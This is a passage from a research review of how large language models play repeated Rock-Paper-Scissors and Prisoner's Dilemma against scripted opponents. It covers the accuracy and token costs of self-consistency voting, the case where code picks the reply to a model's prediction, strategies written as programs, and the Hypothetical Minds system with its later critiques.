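With both changes, the pattern is less clear. DeepSeek R1, the exception under the reversed rules, now falls by about 20 points with voting. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking goes from a positive average to a slightly negative one, although its scores in the five matches without voting varied widely (standard deviation 27.8). Mistral Large got the lowest score of all, −40 in both matches, when it used voting with the zero-shot prompt, compared with an average of −11.6 without voting.

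One result with the normal rules and the tripled payoff is hard to explain if voting only strengthens a model's usual play. With the zero-shot prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged −4.0 against the cycle player over five matches, and the standard deviation of 17.2 means it cannot have scored above 27 in any of them. With voting, it scored 35 in both of its matches, which is the best score it could realistically get. A model can have a weak average even when it is slightly more likely to choose the right move than either wrong one, and voting would then help, but two matches are too few to show that this happened here.

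The gain against the last-move player also appears in only some versions of the game. With the chain-of-thought prompt, voting raises the average from 6.4 to 9.5 under the reversed rules and from 21.8 to 26.2 with the tripled payoff. With both changes, voting lowers the average from 14.1 to 11.9, and only two of the eight variants improve.

Georgousis and colleagues similarly conclude that voting reinforces whatever behavior the prompt already produces and often makes weaker models' bad strategies worse.

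### The cost of extra votes

Three votes use about three times as many tokens as one. Since scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma barely change, points per thousand tokens fall to about a third. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the zero-shot prompt, they fall from 14.0 to 4.9, and for the other seven variants they fall to between 29% and 36% of the original figure. Combining chain-of-thought with voting is even less efficient, at 2.3 points per thousand tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

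In Rock-Paper-Scissors, five votes should reduce the figure to about a fifth if scores stay the same. Averaged over the eight variants, it falls from 1.11 to 0.16 (about a seventh) with the zero-shot prompt and from 0.72 to 0.18 (about a quarter) with chain-of-thought. These averages include matches against the equilibrium player and against copies of the same model, where neither player can expect to score much, so small differences between the ratios mean little.

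For most of these models, asking for reasoning is a better use of tokens than voting on zero-shot answers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single chain-of-thought answer earned more points per token than three zero-shot votes for every variant except Mistral Large. Against the Rock-Paper-Scissors last-move player, switching from the zero-shot prompt to chain-of-thought raised the average by 5 points, while voting on zero-shot answers did not raise it. Adding voting to chain-of-thought raised the average by another 4.6 points but used about five times as many tokens. The extra tokens may be worthwhile in a short match where each point matters, but only if the tester has reason to think the model's most common answer is right.

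### Similar findings outside repeated games

In question answering, too, voting can make a model worse when its most likely answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares the expected accuracy of a 64-answer vote and a single answer on each problem in a hard science benchmark. For small models, voting lowered accuracy on most problems. A preregistered test on 151 held-out problems, with models from two families, confirmed the rate.

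Voting can still raise overall accuracy. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving one problem and a 10% chance of solving each of two others. On each of those two, it gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. With a very large vote, it would always solve the first problem and always fail the other two. Voting hurts it on two problems out of three, but its average accuracy rises from 30% to 33%. The average over eight models in the reversed game hides losses in the same way.

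Adding votes can also improve accuracy at first and then reduce it. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes earlier work that traced this to a mixture of easy and hard questions. For example, suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time and another 45% of the time. Its average accuracy is 65% with one answer and 69% with five votes, but it approaches 50% as more votes are added, because the majority answer to the second question becomes almost certain to be wrong. A match also mixes easy and hard decisions, so the best number of votes may differ between scripted opponents.

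*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined how close the votes were when small Qwen and Gemma models answered each question five times. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two votes, and in 42% to 67% of them the right answer was among the five but lost. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a move can win with two of five votes only if it ties with another move, so Georgousis and colleagues settled every such round at random. Close votes are a less likely cause of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −20.5, because it had to lose almost every round to score that low.

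Reasoning can make a wrong majority look more convincing. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. More matching errors move a model toward the bottom row of the table of wrong answers above, where voting does harm. This is consistent with the gains from chain-of-thought against the last-move player, since reasoning can make the right answer more common overall while making the remaining errors more alike.

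The older ten-game comparison by Duan and colleagues offers little support for voting in games. The models stayed competitive in games that involve chance, but even with voting they lost almost every board-game match to a search program. Voting is unlikely to select a good move that the model rarely finds.

### Can a player tell when the majority is wrong?

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two methods that use little computation to decide from a few answers whether to take a vote, and neither prevented voting from doing harm. Althoubi tested methods that give more weight to answers in which the model seems more confident, and none beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time, so it could rarely correct a mistake.

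Another option is to override the majority answer after more reasoning or a check by another model. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the errors that overrides correct separately from the new errors they introduce, because overall accuracy shows only the difference between the two. When the study used executed programs to override the majority on competition math, different agreement thresholds gave similar accuracy gains but different numbers of new errors. A second model could improve a weaker model's answers, but the study did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

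The same count would be useful in a match. Each voted round produces several answers to the same history, so a tester could compare the majority move with the first answer and record how often the vote turned a lost round into a won one, or the reverse. Total points cannot show this, because matches played with and without voting have different histories once the vote changes a move.

Unlike a model answering an exam question, a player in a repeated game sees the result of every round. A majority that has lost ten rounds in a row to a fixed cycle is probably wrong, however strongly the samples agree. After a run of losses, the player could ignore the vote and try the move that would have won at the same point in the script's previous cycle. Georgousis and colleagues did not test a rule like this. Their prompts included the full record of the model's losses, but in the worst matches the majority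 kept choosing losing moves until the end.

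## Explicit opponent models and strategies written as programs

To exploit a scripted opponent, a player has to notice its pattern, predict its next move, choose the right reply and keep to it for the rest of the match. A model that gets only a prompt each round has to do all of this itself. Some researchers have given part of this work to ordinary code. The clearest gain comes from the simplest design, in which the model predicts the opponent's move and the code picks the reply.

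### The model predicts and code replies

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tested this design in 1,000-round matches against 43 programs from two competitions held in the early 2000s. Some programs are simple scripts, including a cycle player, a last-move player and a frequency player. The two competition winners, Iocaine Powder and Greenberg, predict the opponent in many ways and follow whichever has worked best so far.

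The models were four sizes of Chinchilla, a 2022 family from DeepMind, so the results are dated. In each round, the model received a list of past moves and predicted the opponent's next one. Code then played the move that beats whichever of R, P and S the model rated most likely. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Google's newer Gemma 3 models. The table gives average points per match for three of the Chinchilla models and the largest Gemma model.

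| Opponent | Chinchilla 400M | Chinchilla 7B | Chinchilla 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Rock | 998.0 | 996.0 | 994.0 | 995.0 |
| Cycle player | 983.0 | 995.0 | 1,000.0 | 997.5 |
| Last-move player | 981.0 | 983.0 | 979.0 | 969.8 |
| Frequency player | 598.0 | 871.0 | 919.0 | 936.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | −323.0 | −148.7 | −28.6 | −35.6 |
| Greenberg | −305.9 | −108.6 | −39.8 | −29.3 |
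| Average over all 43 | 110.1 | 198.6 | 201.0 | 193.2 |
| Largest average loss | 323.0 | 165.4 | 45.8 | 67.2 |
| Average minus largest loss | −212.9 | 33.2 | 155.2 | 126.0 |

The last row is the measure that Lanctot and colleagues use to rank players. Chinchilla 70B ranks fourth on it, behind three of the competition programs, but would rank sixth on average points. Even the smallest model won nearly every round against three of the simple scripts. Between the smallest and largest Chinchilla models, the average rose by 91 points and the worst loss shrank by 277, so the larger models improved mainly by losing less to strong opponents.

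The last-move player allows a fair comparison with plain prompting. In Riemer and colleagues' 100-round matches, Mixtral, Llama 3 and Mistral Large 2 had a regret of at least 0.90 points a round against the same script. The smallest Chinchilla model missed only 19 points in 1,000 rounds. Even if it missed all of them in the first 100, its regret over those rounds would be 0.19. (The 24-round matches of Georgousis and colleagues are too short for this argument, because 19 points is most of what a player can win in them.)

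The task is easy for a small model because correct replies make the match repetitive. Once the last-move player starts losing, the same three rounds repeat, and the model only has to continue the pattern. Such copying was weak evidence of understanding when Riemer and colleagues asked for predictions, but it is enough to win here because code turns each prediction into the right move.

Chinchilla 70B's perfect score against the cycle player also involved some luck. It won the opening rounds before any pattern was visible, so its first guesses must have matched the script's order of Rock, Paper and Scissors.

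In this design, the model still has to notice the opponent's pattern and predict the next move, but code chooses the reply and always plays it. The method needs a model call every round, or 1,000 per match, and a programmer has to supply the rules. Using code could help in the reversed version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, since code with the new rules cannot revert to the familiar counters, but neither study tested this. Like social chain-of-thought, the method looks only one round ahead, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would defect even against classical tit-for-tat.

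### A complete program for Rock-Paper-Scissors

Hennes and colleagues move all four steps into code. In their method, Code-Space Response Oracles, a model writes a complete playing program before the match and makes no moves itself. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the method works as follows:

1. Code plays the existing programs against each other and finds an equilibrium mix, a set of probabilities for using each program that none of them can beat.
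2. The model receives the rules, along with the source code or a description of the programs in the mix, and writes a program to beat them.
3. In the version with refinement, a program that loses to the mix goes back to the model with its score, up to ten times.
4. The new program joins the set, and the process repeats for 20 iterations.

The final mix plays the 43 competition programs, which the method does not use during training. The next table compares several versions with the players that predict each move.

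| Player | Average points | Largest average loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written without information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| Programs written from descriptions, no refinement | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Refined programs, written from the code of five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Programs improved with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, predicting each move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
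| Chinchilla 70B, predicting each move | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

On average, the written programs exploit the competition field less than the players that predict each move. One reason is that the method rewards a program for beating the current mix of programs. That mix comes to consist of strong programs, so exploiting weak ones earns little reward. AlphaEvolve, the most powerful search method in the comparison, has the lowest average. Hennes and colleagues call it the most effective at avoiding large losses, but its worst-case figure of 25.2 has an error of 20.3, so it is not clearly better than the refined programs.

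The best of 68 runs averaged 238.3 points, which would place third among the competition programs. But that run was chosen by its score against those same programs, and the version that produced it averaged 167.7.

The winning program handles every step in code. It uses 32 predictors, which look for repeated sequences, fixed cycles, reactions to the program's last move and attempts to predict the program. In each round, every predictor's score is multiplied by 0.985, and it gains 1 point if its last prediction was right. The predictors then vote on the opponent's next move, with each vote weighted by the fifth power of the predictor's score. A predictor that is always right approaches a score of 67, while one that is right a third of the time approaches about 22, so the first gets about 3⁵ = 243 times the weight. Unlike in a self-consistency vote, predictors that keep being wrong soon have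 almost no influence.

Writing a program can also take fewer model calls. The version with refinement needs at most 20 × 11 = 220 calls to write its programs, which can then play any number of matches. However, each call produces a whole program instead of one letter. The program can only find patterns that its predictors cover, and its settings are tuned for 1,000 rounds. An old success takes about 46 rounds to lose half its weight, which is longer than any match in Georgousis and colleagues' study. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini has probably seen strategies for this classic game in its training data.

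### Written strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) had GPT-4o write strategies in plain language for 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma matches, then turn them into Python. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles.

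With the basic prompt, cooperative and neutral strategies scored 2.99 to 3.00 points a round against each other, almost exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation. Aggressive strategies scored 2.09 against cooperative ones, which scored 1.55. This was about 900 points less over the match than an aggressive strategy would have scored by cooperating throughout. When GPT-4o criticized and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones cooperated more and their average against cooperative ones rose to 2.57.

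Willis and colleagues had models write their strategies as programs because models that pick one move at a time can miss basic patterns, such as an opponent that copies them. Many of the programs include code that detects repeated patterns up to a fixed length, and a program cannot drift from its strategy late in a match. Writing programs could therefore help models notice patterns and keep to a reply, but the study does not show how much it helps because the same models did not also play move by move.

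The longer version of the study, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* by Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both versions include tournaments against 11 standard programs, such as tit-for-tat and a random player. In the longer version, cooperative and neutral strategies did well against these programs, while aggressive ones did poorly with the basic prompt. The researchers fixed bugs by hand when the intended behavior was clear and otherwise replaced the strategy, so these scores do not show how well the process would work without human help.

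A fixed strategy can also fail in conditions its author did not plan for. Claude's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 points a round against each other, but only 2.07 when each move had a 10% chance of being switched. With this noise, two players who always tried to cooperate would still average 2.89, and two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25. Most of the loss therefore came from retaliation after accidental defections. Claude's strategies did better, averaging 2.51, when Claude first planned for a real-world scenario such as a trade negotiation and then adapted the plan to the game.

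### Working out the opponent's program

A program could choose a better reply if it had the opponent's rule. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models write Prisoner's Dilemma programs that can read the opponent's source code. This setup assumes that a program has much more information than the opponent's past moves.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) instead has models reconstruct a hidden program from its behavior. The test includes 75 fixed programs from five games, including poker and BattleSnake. A model watches the target play, writes code that should make the same choices, and revises it over five rounds. It can also design opponents to provoke informative moves from the target. The score is the share of the initial difference in behavior that the model's code removes.

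GPT-5 removed 72% of the difference and GPT-oss-120b removed 34%. Designing opponents helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average gain was close to zero for two of the four models tested. Such experiments are like defecting once to find out whether a cooperative partner is playing tit-for-tat, and the results suggest that models do not always use them well.

Rahmani and colleagues then gave each model its own reconstruction and asked it to write a program to beat the target. Having the reconstruction gave the models a measurable advantage, especially the weaker ones, which otherwise struggled to write effective counter-strategies. A written account of the opponent's rule can therefore also help a model choose a reply. These games are much more complex than Rock-Paper-Scissors, so the percentages can't be compared with the match scores above.

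### Forming and testing guesses

Hypothetical Minds keeps the model in charge of play but adds a system for testing its guesses about the opponent. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built it mainly on GPT-4. The model writes a guess about the opponent's strategy in plain language, such as "the opponent counters my last move." It then uses several guesses separately to predict what the opponent will do next. After each encounter, code updates the value V of each guess:

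V ← V + 0.3(r − V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a guess reaches 0.7, the model bases its plans on it. If no guess has reached 0.7, it uses the latest one.

If a guess starts at zero, four correct predictions raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so it passes the 0.7 threshold only on the fourth. A single wrong prediction always takes it back below the threshold, since even a value of 1 falls to 0.4. This makes the rule poorly suited to noisy opponents. If a script follows its strategy 80% of the time, a correct guess about that strategy still mispredicts the other 20% of moves, so its value averages only 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

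Cross and colleagues tested the system in games where players walk around a map and collect items that stand for moves. The table compares the system with other GPT-4 agents. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, PlanReAct adds a planning step, and Reflexion keeps notes on its mistakes. Scores are averages over five episodes and can't be compared with scores from ordinary matches.

| Game and opponent | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | ReAct |
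|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, always Rock | 50.5 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 14.3 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, last-move player | 23.2 | 21.1 | −3.5 | −2.3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unconditional cooperator | 78.7 | 78.8 | 87.2 | 77.3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, constant defector | 21.9 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 33.9 | 35.8 |

Testing guesses about the opponent helped most against tit-for-tat and an opponent that always played Rock. Cross and colleagues report that their system had a reliable advantage in every scenario of the two-player Rock-Paper-Scissors game, but its 2-point lead over PlanReAct against the last-move player is well within the margin of error. The system did no better than the other agents against the two Prisoner's Dilemma opponents that always made the same move.

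When Cross and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that keeping old guesses mattered, especially against the last-move player. GPT-4 found the right rule by reasoning alone only some of the time. The system therefore helps the model notice the opponent's rule and predict its moves, and a confirmed guess also helps the model keep to a plan, but the model still chooses its own reply. An episode cost about $10 with GPT-4, compared with $4 for PlanReAct. With the default settings, each update needs at least eight model calls until a guess passes the threshold, and two afterward.

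### Does Hypothetical Minds fail against tit-for-tat?

*Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) reports the opposite result for tit-for-tat. Liu, Zhang and Wen ran their own version of Hypothetical Minds with GPT-4o in ten-round matches. In each round, two cooperators got 6 points each, two defectors got 2 each, and a lone defector got 10 while the cooperator got nothing. In their account, the system predicts that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects to get the 10 points. Tit-for-tat then defects too, and both players keep getting 2 points a round.

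The tit-for-tat script always defects in round 10, so cooperating throughout earns 9 × 6 = 54 points. Constant defection earns 10 + 9 × 2 = 28. The highest possible total is 60, from cooperating for eight rounds and then defecting twice. A player stuck in mutual defection can escape by cooperating once, which loses 2 points in that round but gains 4 in each later round of mutual cooperation.

The two studies use different models, payoffs and game environments, so their results need not conflict. The results may also depend on how the model turns its guess into a move. In the original system, the model uses its best guess to write a plan, which can take later rounds into account. Liu and colleagues say their version chooses the best immediate reply, which is always defection. This difference fits the argument in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot,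 provably* that a player must compare plans for later rounds to sustain cooperation.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Reflective Hypothetical Mind, adds a review of past rounds and a step that changes the strategy if results are poor. In their example match, the new system breaks the cycle by cooperating, and tit-for-tat then cooperates again. The new system also had the highest average against tit-for-tat, though the paper shows the averages only in bar charts.

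The published formulas do not explain this success. They define regret as the payoff from the best reply to the opponent's current move minus the player's actual payoff. Cooperation then has a regret of 4 if the opponent cooperates and 2 if it defects, while defection always has a regret of zero. A strategy's score is its weighted expected payoff minus its weighted regret, so defection scores higher in each round whatever the weights. If the system learned to cooperate, it was probably because the model reflected in writing on earlier rounds. The paper's proof that the method converges does not cover tit-for-tat either, because it assumes that the opponent's behavior does not depend on the player's moves.

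The extra steps did not help against every opponent. Plain GPT-4o, with one prompt per round, had the highest average against grim trigger and against two other LLMs. In 20-round Rock-Paper-Scissors matches, the new system had the highest average against all five scripts, although the original did about as well against the three that never change their move. Of the other two scripts, one cycles through the moves and one copies the player's last move. Mistral Large apparently tends to go from Rock to Paper to Scissors, which would beat the copying script in every round after the first and could also beat the cycling one, so high scores against these two may not come from adaptation.
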